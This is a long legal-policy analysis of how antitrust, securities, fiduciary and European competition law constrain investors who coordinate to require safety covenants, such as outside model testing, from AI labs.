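The Washington lawyers who lost *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had a sympathetic cause. About 100 of them handled most of the cases in which the city paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, and wanted $35. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases, and the city gave in within two weeks.

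The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that defendants got better lawyers after the increase. It still held the boycott per se illegal, because competitors had agreed on a price and refused to work until they got it. The Court wrote that "no matter how altruistic the motives" of the lawyers, their immediate aim was higher pay.

By the same reasoning, funds would be fixing a price if they agreed, outside a joint investment, to value Lab D at no more than $50 billion. A safety covenant (a binding promise in the investment contract) is different from a price term, but the line between them isn't always clear. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Court held that beer wholesalers had in effect fixed prices when they agreed to stop giving shops short-term credit. A lab could argue that an expensive covenant likewise raises the price of capital.

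In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of a civil rights boycott, even though the boycotters meant to hurt merchants' business. Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had stopped shopping at white merchants' stores in 1966 to demand desegregation, jobs and fair treatment. The merchants sued under state law, and a court awarded them about $1.25 million, but the Supreme Court reversed the award. The residents were seeking equal rights rather than a commercial advantage. The Court relied on this difference when it later ruled against the Washington lawyers, who stood to be paid more if their boycott succeeded.

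A church and a charity that had no money in the AI industry and jointly refused to buy shares in any AI company would have the best claim to similar protection. An appeals court decision, *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), gives that claim some support. The women's group had persuaded other organisations not to hold conventions in states that hadn't ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, and the court held that the Sherman Act didn't cover this political campaign. But the campaign targeted state legislatures rather than a company. A political motive also isn't always enough to protect a boycott. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled under labour law against dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan.

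Venture funds would have a much weaker claim, because they expect to profit from the terms they negotiate. Some would also profit from Lab D's failure. If five funds together owned 3% of a competitor that gained $2 billion in value when Lab D ran short of money, they would make $60 million. The funds might sincerely fear a catastrophe, but the lawyers were also sincerely concerned for their clients, and that did not protect them.

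### Investing as a group

In a typical funding round for a private company, a lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company, and other funds then decide whether to join. Although this would look like competitors fixing a price if taken out of context, it is normally legal because the funds are making an investment together that might be too large or risky for any of them alone.

Courts call a restriction "ancillary" if it serves a legitimate joint project. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this with a "naked" restraint, which is unconnected to the project's main purpose. A safety covenant in a joint investment is probably ancillary, because it protects the funds' investment. A promise to stay out of other labs' funding rounds would be much harder to justify as ancillary.

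In *Dahl v. Bain Capital*, shareholders claimed that private equity firms, which had often bought large companies together in "club deals", had conspired to hold down the prices. The shareholders cited an email in which a Blackstone executive told a founder of KKR that "in opposition we can cost each other a lot of money". In 2013 a federal judge rejected the claim of a single conspiracy covering 27 deals, but he let the shareholders pursue a narrower claim that the firms had agreed not to outbid each other once a deal was announced. Seven firms settled for a total of $590.5 million in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether that agreement existed.

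Securities law gives some syndicates further protection. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, sixty investors sued ten investment banks that had jointly sold shares in hundreds of technology companies, claiming that the banks made buyers pay extra for popular shares. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that the antitrust suit couldn't proceed because it was clearly incompatible with securities law. The SEC had power over the banks' conduct and used it, the conduct was central to the securities markets, and courts applying antitrust law might forbid what the SEC allowed.

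This protection would be more useful to the banks selling a lab's shares to the public than to venture funds in a private round. The regulator supervises private rounds much less closely, and no securities rule seems to govern whether funds may jointly insist on outside testing. Without a likely conflict with securities law, a court would have little reason to set antitrust law aside.

### Creditors who bargain together

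Lenders have more freedom to act together once a borrower owes them money. After United Airlines went bankrupt, trustees for investors who had financed some of its aircraft negotiated as a group and tried to repossess planes. A bankruptcy judge stopped them at United's request. In *United Airlines v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an appeals court reversed the judge, reasoning that lenders compete when they make loans and may cooperate afterwards to collect what the borrower owes.

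By analogy, if Lab D had promised outside testing in its last funding round and then broken the promise, the investors in that round could probably demand the testing together, because they would be enforcing a bargain they had already made.

A suit by Optimum Communications, an internet provider formerly called Altice USA, raises the question of whether this freedom extends to new loans. In November 2025 Optimum sued Apollo, Ares, BlackRock and other creditors, alleging that they had worked together to freeze it out of the American credit market (Bloomberg Law's *Altice USA Sues Apollo, Ares, BlackRock Over Cooperation Pact* (2025)). The creditors had signed an agreement in 2024 that allegedly barred each of them from dealing with Optimum unless two thirds approved (MLex's *Optimum Communications files amended US claims against debt holders over boycott* (2026)). Optimum claims that the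 group holds 99% of the company's debt and controls about 88% of the market for lending to heavily indebted companies.

Creditors sign these agreements because a borrower in trouble can offer some of them a better deal at the others' expense, which lawyers call "creditor-on-creditor violence" (Crowell & Moring, *Optimum's Shot Across the Bow*, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Cooperation, Not a Cartel* argues that borrowers benefit too, because negotiating with one group costs less than negotiating with each lender. That is a good argument for bargaining together over old debts, but a less convincing one for stopping a member from offering a new loan. An agreement not to fund an AI lab would be about new money.

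The court may never decide the question. In February 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to pause discovery while she considered the lenders' motion to dismiss (Bloomberg Law, *Altice Suit Against Lenders to Proceed Pending Dismissal Request* (2026)). She doesn't appear to have ruled on that motion. In October the two sides were reportedly close to a deal that would give the lenders control of Optimum and settle litigation (Hearn, *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation* (2026)). Optimum then skipped $102.5 million of interest due in November and $76 million due on 1 December while talks continued (Hooke, *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment* (2026)).

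### Advertisers who stopped spending

Advertisers provide the closest recent example of companies accused of withholding money together over values. The World Federation of Advertisers ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which set standards for the online content that brands should avoid appearing beside. Many advertisers cut their spending on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In 2024 X sued the federation and several brands, alleging an illegal boycott, and the federation closed the alliance within days.

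Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026, writing that "X has not stated an antitrust injury" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). An antitrust injury is a loss caused by reduced competition, and X's lost revenue didn't qualify. X hadn't alleged that the boycott was meant to help a competing social media company take over the market, according to LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026).

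If other courts agreed, Lab D would struggle to sue funds that had refused it money for safety reasons, unless a competing lab was behind the refusal. But the reasoning can be challenged. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, points out that when competitors bargain jointly with a trading partner, the partner is harmed directly, as in the cases about the engineers, the dentists and the Washington lawyers. American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* accepts that X's losses would count if the boycott had unlawfully reduced competition, but takes no position on whether it did. Separating those two questions seems better, and it would make the funds defend the effects of their agreement rather than dispute who may sue.

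X settled with the federation in July (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*) but is still pursuing its appeal against ten advertisers. The Justice Department took X's side in August (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*). In November the brands asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The Fifth Circuit's decision will matter to investors because it will also bind the judge in Texas v. BlackRock.

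The FTC had more success attaching conditions to a merger. Omnicom, which buys advertising for many companies, wanted to acquire its rival Interpublic in 2025. The FTC's order forbids Omnicom to base its choice of media companies on outside standards of journalism or ethics, according to MediaPost's *Advocacy Groups Back Media Matters In Fight Over 'Ad Boycott' Probe*. Omnicom accepted the order so that it could complete the purchase, which means the order doesn't show what a court would have required.

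It doesn't bind investors either, but it suggests how this FTC might view an asset manager that used one organisation's safety ratings to exclude labs from all its clients' funds. The manager would be safer if each client chose the exclusion.

### Five funds and one covenant

Suppose five venture funds are each ready to put $500 million into Lab D, together a quarter of the $10 billion it wants. All five want the same covenant, requiring outside evaluators to test each new frontier model and the board to consider the results before release. The legal risk depends on what else the funds agree on.

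| What the five funds agree | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| To make a joint offer that includes the covenant, with each fund free to invest separately | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
| Not to invest in Lab D without the covenant, with no plan for a joint investment | Rule of reason; harder to justify |
| Not to invest in any lab without the covenant, now or later | Rule of reason; riskier as more investors join |
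| To insist on the covenant and a maximum valuation, with no joint investment | Probably per se illegal |
| To cut Lab D off together with a competing lab that supplies its computing power | Possibly per se illegal |

The second row differs from the first in what the funds give up. Suppose the covenant would cost Lab D $20 million. If the funds acted separately, Lab D could offer one of them a 2% discount on its shares, worth about $10 million, to invest without the covenant. Both would be better off, although the public might not be. The agreement prevents that deal. With a joint offer, Lab D can still approach each fund separately, and the funds can argue that they would not have invested without the covenant.

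A plaintiff would also have to show that the funds could affect competition. Their $2.5 billion is small beside the $110 billion that OpenAI announced from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and in a good year for fundraising Lab D could replace them easily. In a bad year, the five might be the only investors willing to fund it. Investors face a trade-off because a coalition large enough to force a lab to accept its terms is also large enough to have market power.

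The covenant should apply only to Lab D's own models. A promise to stop training when a competitor stops would bring back the problems of a conditional pause. The 2026 bill in Congress might not help the funds, because its sponsors didn't intend it to protect boycotts.

The funds could get most of what they want by agreeing only on a single joint offer. The American venture capital association publishes model contracts that investors can adapt, and a standard safety covenant could work the same way. One fund would lead the round and propose the covenant, and the other four would decide whether to join after seeing the terms. If Lab D refused, the joint offer would lapse, and each fund would decide for itself whether to invest anyway.

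## Which securities and fiduciary rules limit investors who coordinate?

An investor coalition that complies with antitrust law must also follow rules on owning shares and managing other people's money. Most of these rules require investors to disclose their plans, wait before buying shares, or show that they are acting for their savers' financial benefit. Few forbid investors to work together. The disclosure rules matter most to the giant asset managers, while a pension fund with a small stake in a lab faces more legal risk from its duties to savers.

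Some of the rules apply only once a company has registered its shares with the SEC, which it has to do when it lists on a stock exchange. OpenAI is still private, so those rules don't apply to it yet.

| Rule | Private labs, such as OpenAI | Listed companies, such as Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by investors or groups with more than 5% | No | Yes |
| Notifying the government before buying a large holding | Yes | Yes |
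| Ban on shared directors between competitors | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholder proposals under SEC rules | No | Yes |
| Duties to savers | Yes | Yes |

### When investors become a "group"

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake publicly. Investors could avoid this by splitting a large stake among themselves, so the law treats people who act together to acquire, hold or sell shares as a single investor, called a group. The SEC counts voting as part of holding.

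Suppose three funds own 2.1%, 1.9% and 1.4% of a listed lab. Separately, none of them has to report its stake. If they agree to vote against the board's chair unless the lab admits outside testers, the law treats them as one investor that has acquired 5.4% of the lab, even though none of them has bought more shares. Without the smallest fund, the other two would hold 4.0% together and still wouldn't have to report.

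Investors can form a group without a written agreement. According to SEC guidance (2023), similar behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of a group, but circumstantial evidence can be enough to prove one. Courts have relied on strategy meetings with lawyers, coordinated share purchases and a shared wish to reduce certain executives' role. They infer antitrust conspiracies in much the same way, using "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond parallel conduct.

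A group normally has five business days to file a Schedule 13D. Its members must disclose who they are, how they paid for their shares, what they want from the company and what they have agreed with each other, and they must update the form within two business days of any important change. Schedule 13G is a shorter form for investors who aren't trying to influence control of the company. A group can use it only if every member qualifies, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining "Group" Status of Investors* (2026) points out. The three funds probably wouldn't qualify, because of their threat to the chair.

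Activist hedge funds routinely file Schedule 13D, but filing one would be awkward for an AI coalition because its members would be stating publicly that they have agreed to act together. That would help a Section 1 plaintiff prove an agreement, though not that the agreement restrained trade.

If a group owns more than 10%, its members can also become insiders, who must give the company any profit they make from buying and selling its shares within six months. The six pension funds in the earlier example, with 14% of Lab A, could face this rule if Lab A were listed and they agreed on how to vote.

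A coalition of investors would struggle to own 5% of any of the largest labs. At Anthropic's listing value, a 5% stake is worth $75 billion, and twenty funds with 0.1% each would own only 2%. The 5% threshold matters mainly if a very large index fund manager joins. If the manager owns 4.9%, an agreement with one fund that owns 0.2% would create a group above 5%.

Investors who form a group before OpenAI lists could file the short-form Schedule 13G after the listing, even if they want to influence control, because they will have acquired their shares before the rule applied. But if a new member with more than 2% joins later, the whole group would have to file Schedule 13D, according to staff answers that the SEC (2017) last updated in November 2026.

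### What investors can discuss freely

The 2023 guidance leaves a good deal of room for collective engagement. In the SEC's view, investors don't become a group merely by:

- exchanging views about a company, including about a joint engagement strategy that doesn't seek control or a campaign to vote against a director;
- meeting the company's managers together;
- jointly recommending changes to the board's structure, as long as they don't discuss individual directors or commit their votes;
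- jointly submitting a non-binding shareholder proposal;
- announcing how they will vote and why.

The main danger is that investors make a commitment to each other. Those who promise each other to vote against directors if the company ignores their proposal have gone beyond exchanging views. Publishing campaign material with an activist investor may also suggest that they are acting as a group. So the funds could jointly ask Anthropic to create a board committee on catastrophic risk, provided that each decided for itself what to do if Anthropic refused.

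Under the guidance, talking is safe "alone and without more", but the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come mainly from finance, business and law, complains that nobody knows what "more" means. If an index fund discusses a director with an activist, reaches its own view and votes the same way, the committee fears that someone could later cite the matching votes as evidence of a group. It wants the SEC to require proof of an actual agreement.

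This fairly describes why lawyers tell large funds to say little. But the committee exaggerates how clear the law was before 2023, since courts in the 1970s were already inferring from circumstantial evidence that investors had formed a group.

SEC staff said on 17 November 2026 that investors don't form a group merely by jointly negotiating a purchase of new shares from a company through a lead investor or a shared lawyer. Each investor must decide independently whether to invest, and must sign for itself. The contract can't require them to act together afterwards. Five funds that negotiated a safety covenant with a listed lab could probably meet these conditions.

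### When pressure costs an investor the short form

The largest asset managers often own more than 5% of a company on their own, and they file Schedule 13G. For almost a decade, SEC staff guidance gave them a safe harbour for engaging with companies (Esanu 2026). In February 2025 the staff replaced that guidance with a stricter version.

Under the new guidance, a shareholder may still tell managers its views and how they might affect its votes. But a shareholder that "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures" may be influencing control, and so may no longer be able to use the short form. The staff's examples include recommending a particular action on social or environmental policy while stating or implying that the shareholder will otherwise vote against the company's directors.

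Suppose a manager owns 6% of a publicly traded AI lab. It can tell the lab that it values outside testing and considers it when voting. If it adds that it will oppose the chair next spring unless the lab hires evaluators, it may have to file Schedule 13D. It then could not vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing. A hedge fund can accept that, but an index fund has to keep buying every company in its index as new money comes in.

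BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies after the guidance appeared. Many institutional investors changed how they engaged, and some cancelled or delayed routine meetings or attended them in "listen-only" mode, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* (2026).

On 2 September 2026 the staff relaxed the position slightly but kept the ban on pressure. An investor doesn't lose the short form merely by attending a meeting that the company requested, discussing its views with someone who is campaigning for votes, or asking a company to clarify its disclosures. A lab that wants its shareholders' views on safety can therefore help them keep the short form by requesting the meeting itself. Gibson Dunn advise both sides to record who asked for each meeting.

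These are staff opinions, and a court could disagree with them. The guidance discourages threats mostly from the shareholders with the most votes. A pension fund that acts alone and owns 0.1% of a lab can threaten to vote against the chair without filing anything, while a manager with 6% has good reason not to make the same threat.

### Notifying the government before buying shares

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a large investor must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days, before it acquires voting shares that take its holding above a threshold, which is about $134 million in 2026. Congress wrote the rule with mergers in mind, but the largest labs are so valuable that small stakes exceed the threshold. At Anthropic's listing value, $134 million is less than 0.01% of the company.

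Most investors avoid this through an exemption for holdings of up to 10% bought solely for investment, which means the buyer must not intend to take part in the company's "basic business decisions". This exemption is separate from the similar one in Section 7. When the FTC wrote its rules in 1978, it listed conduct that could be inconsistent with the exemption, including nominating a director, proposing something that needs shareholders' approval, asking other shareholders for their votes, and competing with the company. Because Google competes with Anthropic, it would struggle to use the exemption to buy voting shares in Anthropic.

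The best-known case involved ValueAct, an activist investment firm. After the oilfield companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes agreed to merge in 2014, ValueAct bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in the two competitors without notifying the government. The Justice Department sued in April 2016, quoting internal documents in which the firm planned to help the merger go through and to influence the companies' strategy if it failed. ValueAct settled that July for $11 million, then a record for such a violation, without admitting to breaking the law.

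Because the case settled, no court decided how much engagement is too much. ValueAct's plans concerned the merger and the companies' business strategy, which is very different from asking about safety tests. But an investor that held shares in two competing labs and discussed by email getting both to delay their models would be in a position similar to ValueAct's.

The Act doesn't add up a coalition's holdings as section 13(d) does, and it exempts purchases by states and their agencies, which should cover most American public pension funds. Private asset managers are more exposed. Joining a campaign after buying shares doesn't make the earlier purchase a violation, but the investor may have to notify the government before buying more. The fine for failing to notify can exceed $50,000 a day. The SEC's staff have said that losing the Act's investment-only exemption doesn't automatically disqualify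 an investor from using Schedule 13G.

### Directors at two labs

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Its exceptions for small companies and for pairs that compete in only a small part of their business would not help the leading labs. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove the shared director did any harm. The usual remedy is for the director to resign.

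The antitrust agencies also apply the ban to an investor that puts different people on the two boards, on the theory that those people represent the same firm. A venture firm with one partner on Lab A's board and another on Lab B's would be at risk of violating it, although the firm could own shares in both labs and attend their shareholder meetings.

Microsoft, which both invests in OpenAI and competes with it, gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. In January 2025 the agencies filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that companies can't avoid the ban by appointing observers, and that a resignation doesn't necessarily end a claim. They took no position on the facts of the case.

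This restricts whom an AI coalition can ask labs to appoint as directors. Few people have the expertise to oversee catastrophic risk, so investors might want the same respected researcher on several labs' boards. Each lab would need a different researcher, and the agencies might still object if the researchers served as the coalition's representatives.

### Shareholder proposals under Rule 14a-8

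Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder put a short proposal in the materials that a listed company sends before its annual meeting. Without the rule, the shareholder might have to pay to contact all the other shareholders. Most proposals are requests that the board can ignore even if they pass.

Investors have already used the rule to put proposals about AI to a vote. A proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote in 2024, and one at Microsoft on AI-generated misinformation won about 21% in December 2023. Neither proposal was about catastrophic risk. Even where founders control the outcome, such a vote publicly shows the board what other shareholders think.

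New shareholders also have to wait before submitting a proposal, because the rule requires an investor to have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Anyone who first bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026 can't submit one before November 2027, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

Companies used to ask SEC staff for a letter before leaving out a shareholder proposal, saying the staff wouldn't recommend enforcement action. These letters weren't binding, but they played a key part in which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The staff stopped answering most requests in November 2025 and all requests on 14 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *SEC Announces Decision to Stop Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests*, 2026). Shareholders filed six federal lawsuits over excluded proposals, and five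 ended in their favour, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026).

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, and that state law and companies' own documents should decide which proposals shareholders can make (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026)). Comments closed on 20 November. The rule was still in force on 1 December, but a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meetings, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026).

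Two related proposals would make campaigning harder:

- **Default votes.** If a shareholder raised a proposal that the company had left out of its materials, managers could vote other shareholders' proxies on it unless those shareholders ticked a box to stop them.
- **Letters to other shareholders.** Large shareholders who write to others about a vote, without asking to vote on their behalf, currently have to post the letter on the SEC's website. The SEC would end both the duty and the option to do so, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains.

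The SEC estimates that abolishing Rule 14a-8 would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, an activist who files shareholder proposals, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on their benefits. He cites research in which passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price. That research is weak evidence about AI safety proposals, but $49,000 is a trivial cost for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

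State law could be much more restrictive. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies limit proposals to shareholders who own at least $1 million or 3% of the shares and who solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. A pension fund could meet the $1 million test, but a small charity probably couldn't.

Abolishing shareholder proposals could push investors towards riskier methods. A joint proposal is public, doesn't bind the company and doesn't by itself create a group. Without that option, investors would have to rely more on private meetings and votes against directors. Those tactics can make a manager ineligible to file Schedule 13G, and Judge Kernodle cited them as evidence in Texas v. BlackRock.

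### Duties to savers

Anyone who invests a saver's pension owes that saver a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the saver's interests first. For most private employers' plans, this duty comes from ERISA, a 1974 federal law. ERISA requires loyalty, or acting solely in the members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing their benefits, and prudence, or the care that a skilled investor would take. State law sets similar duties for public employees' funds.

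In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a pilot sued his employer on behalf of members of its retirement plans. He objected to the plans letting BlackRock manage money and vote shares while it pursued climate goals, not to the quality of the funds. In January 2025, federal judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled that American had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's ESG aims influence the plans. He found no breach of the duty of prudence, because American had followed normal industry practice.

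In his final judgment that September, O'Connor awarded no damages because the pilot hadn't proved that the plan lost money (*Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*, 2025). He instead issued a permanent injunction that requires American to appoint independent members to its benefits committee and prevent proxy voting for non-financial reasons, according to Ballotpedia's *Judge restricts ESG use in American Airlines 401(k) plan*. He later awarded the pilot's lawyers $4.6 million in fees (Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al*).

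As of February 2026, no other court had ruled on the substance of how ERISA applies to ESG investing, according to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026). The *Spence* decision doesn't bind other judges, but it worries large plans because many of them use managers that have made similar statements. A pensions lawyer told Bloomberg Government that this is "not a rare fact pattern" (*American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*). In response, an employer could tell its managers to stay out of an AI coalition, even if the coalition had never cost anybody money.

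The federal government is moving in the same direction. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has said it will replace a Biden-era rule that accepted some ESG strategies. The House has also passed a bill to restrict ESG investing in retirement plans, though it can't become law without the Senate.

Some states already require public funds to consider only financial factors. Florida's 2023 law, which covers both investing and voting, allows a fund to consider anything it prudently expects to materially affect an investment's risk or return, but not the advancement of social, political or ideological interests. A Florida fund could therefore support outside testing because an accident might ruin the lab, but not solely because an accident might kill people.

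### Is catastrophic risk a financial risk?

Supporters of collective engagement answer that a catastrophe would also be very bad for pensions. A fund can protect itself against one company's failure by owning many others, but it can't diversify away a disaster that damages the whole economy. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon has argued that index funds should focus on such market-wide risks, an approach he calls "systematic stewardship".

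Suppose a pension fund has $200 billion, including $2 billion of shares in Lab A. Outside testing would lower Lab A's value by 1%, costing the fund $20 million. An AI disaster would reduce the value of its other investments by 30%, or about $59 billion. If testing lowers the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the fund expects to save $59 million, almost three times the cost. The expected saving falls to about $6 million if the reduction is only 0.01 percentage points, and the fund would then lose money by asking for testing.

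Nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so a sceptical judge could say the fund chose its estimate to justify a decision it had already made on moral grounds. In the January 2025 ruling, O'Connor complained that BlackRock had given little more than lip service to how its climate work would benefit clients. A fund would have a stronger defence if it estimated the costs and benefits before joining a coalition and rejected some requests because they cost too much.

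Other critics doubt that investors are allowed to sacrifice one company's value to protect another's. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, argue that corporate law generally treats the value of each company separately. Florida's wording raises the same problem because it refers to the risk and return of "an investment", which doesn't obviously cover a request that lowers Lab A's value to protect a fund's holdings in banks and hospitals. The objection is weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

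In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Roberto Tallarita writes about climate and points to conflicts between an asset manager's clients. A manager might run a global fund that would gain from slower AI development and a technology fund that would lose, and it owes a separate duty to the investors in each. A pension fund with a single diversified portfolio mostly avoids this conflict, which is another reason pension funds are better placed than asset managers to lead an AI coalition.

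The portfolio argument works well for cheap requests, such as board oversight or published test results, whose benefits to Lab A alone might easily exceed their cost. The argument for a long delay depends almost entirely on the size of the risk and on whether rival labs would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

This fiduciary justification also creates a problem under antitrust law. To satisfy its duty, a fund would record that it wanted safer labs because they would raise the value of its whole portfolio. If it also owned the labs' competitors, a plaintiff could cite that record as evidence of a financial motive for making them compete less. The 2026 bill to exempt AI safety agreements might not help, because it protects only people who act for the exclusive purpose of reducing the listed security risks, while ERISA requires a plan's managers to act for the exclusive purpose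 of providing benefits. A fund might argue that it reduced the risk to protect the benefits, but it would have to show one court that its purpose was safety under the bill and convince another that its purpose was financial under ERISA.

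## How do the rules differ outside the United States?

European and British competition law gives investors somewhat more freedom than American law to act together in pressing companies. In both places, an agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if its benefits are large enough, even if American courts would treat the same agreement as illegal per se. But the most generous British rule covers only climate change, and no competition authority seems to have published guidance on agreements about catastrophic AI risk. American antitrust law also covers foreign agreements that harm competition in the United States, so funds can't escape it by meeting in London or Tokyo.

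| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors agree to limit output | Usually illegal per se, with no justification allowed | Presumed harmful, but may qualify for an exemption | Same as the EU |
| Benefits to people who aren't customers | Don't count | Count only as far as customers share them | Count for climate agreements, if the people are UK consumers |
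| Official advice in advance | Possible, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue | Possible, with no promise against fines | Offered for environmental agreements, with protection from British fines |
| Private damages | Three times the loss | The actual loss | The actual loss |

### Article 101 and its exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between businesses that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Price-fixing and limits on output usually count as restrictions by object, so the European Commission can condemn them without measuring their effects. This resembles the American per se rule. For other agreements, the Commission examines the effects on price, output, quality, choice and innovation.

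The main difference from American law is in the article's third paragraph. It exempts an agreement of either type if the businesses prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to those benefits.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- Competition survives for a substantial part of the products.

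Labs that agreed to pause could therefore at least try to justify it in Europe.

Investors can be liable under Article 101 even if they don't sell AI. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and collected sales data for a cartel of companies that made additives for plastics. It sold no additives itself, but in 2015 the EU's highest court upheld two fines of €174,000 each against it. A fund that passed Lab A's promise to Lab B would be in a similar position.

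In other ways, investors face less risk in the EU than in the United States. The EU has no close equivalent of Section 7, because its merger rules cover only purchases that give the buyer control. Customers can recover only what they lost, and a defendant that pays more than its share can ask the others to contribute. But the Commission can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Does AI safety count as "sustainability"?

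In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The chapter defines sustainable development as using today's resources "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The goals it lists include human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as climate, and the list isn't exhaustive.

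A lawyer could argue that a disaster caused by AI would harm future generations at least as much as pollution does. But the definition is about consuming resources, and the chapter doesn't mention AI, so it is hard to predict how the Commission would decide.

The exemption in Article 101 is open to every agreement, whatever its purpose, so the "sustainability" label matters less than it might seem. A sustainability agreement mostly gains easier treatment at the start. If the parties can show that sustainability is their main aim, and this raises reasonable doubt that the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission has to examine its effects. This does not apply to disguised cartels.

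The chapter also describes agreements that generally fall outside Article 101. Some concern companies' internal conduct, such as how much paper they print. Board oversight of catastrophic risk is also internal, and it doesn't limit what a lab sells. Others are agreements to obey precise requirements in binding treaties that governments have failed to enforce. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is probably too general to supply such requirements.

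The Commission offers a safe harbour to groups that write standards, with six conditions. Any interested competitor must be able to help write the standard, adoption must be voluntary, and companies that adopt it must be free to go further. Participants may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and latecomers must be able to join. Finally, the companies covered must together hold no more than 20% of the market, unless the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality.

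The leading labs together have more than 20% of the market, so to qualify, a shared safety test would have to leave prices and quality roughly unchanged. A label for models that pass might qualify, but a promise not to release models that fail wouldn't, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the output of the products concerned.

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI labs that agreed to do no more safety testing than the law requires could face the same charge.

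### Whether benefits to outsiders count

The hardest condition for a pause to meet is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The Commission requires that consumers in the affected market be no worse off overall. Benefits to everyone else play only "a very minor role", according to *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023), which contrasts this with Austria's more generous approach.

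The Commission counts wider benefits that customers share. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel breathe the cleaner air, so their part of that benefit counts. Cleaner water where sustainable cotton grows doesn't count as a benefit to people in Europe who buy the clothes, unless they are willing to pay extra for it. Reducing AI risk is more like the fuel example, because a pandemic would threaten a lab's customers wherever they lived.

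In the earlier example, three labs' delay cost their customers $500 million and saved the world an expected $10 billion. If those customers received 1% of the saving, or $100 million, the agreement would fail in Europe too. But the Commission also counts indirect customers, such as the customers of a bank that uses Lab A's model. If direct and indirect customers together received 10% of the saving, their share would be $1 billion, twice the cost.

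That calculation is too favourable to the labs, because the Commission wants benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable", and nobody can verify that a delay removes a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The guidelines allow other evidence where figures are unavailable and give weight to reports from public authorities and academic bodies, so a government assessment of a specific danger would help. The Commission also warns that when benefits are spread across a large section of society, customers are less likely to overlap substantially with the beneficiaries.

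The Commission accepts that competitors may need an agreement when whoever moves first would lose out, which is the labs' situation. But the agreement has to cover enough of the market to work. If only two of ten washing machine makers gave up polluting models, customers could buy from the other eight. A pause that left out a strong lab would have the same weakness.

The EU's AI Act also makes a restrictive agreement harder to justify. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can't claim they need such an agreement to do what the law already requires of each of them separately. They could claim to need one to meet a substantially higher standard. A short pause would also meet the last condition more easily, since a temporary loss of competition is acceptable if competition then recovers.

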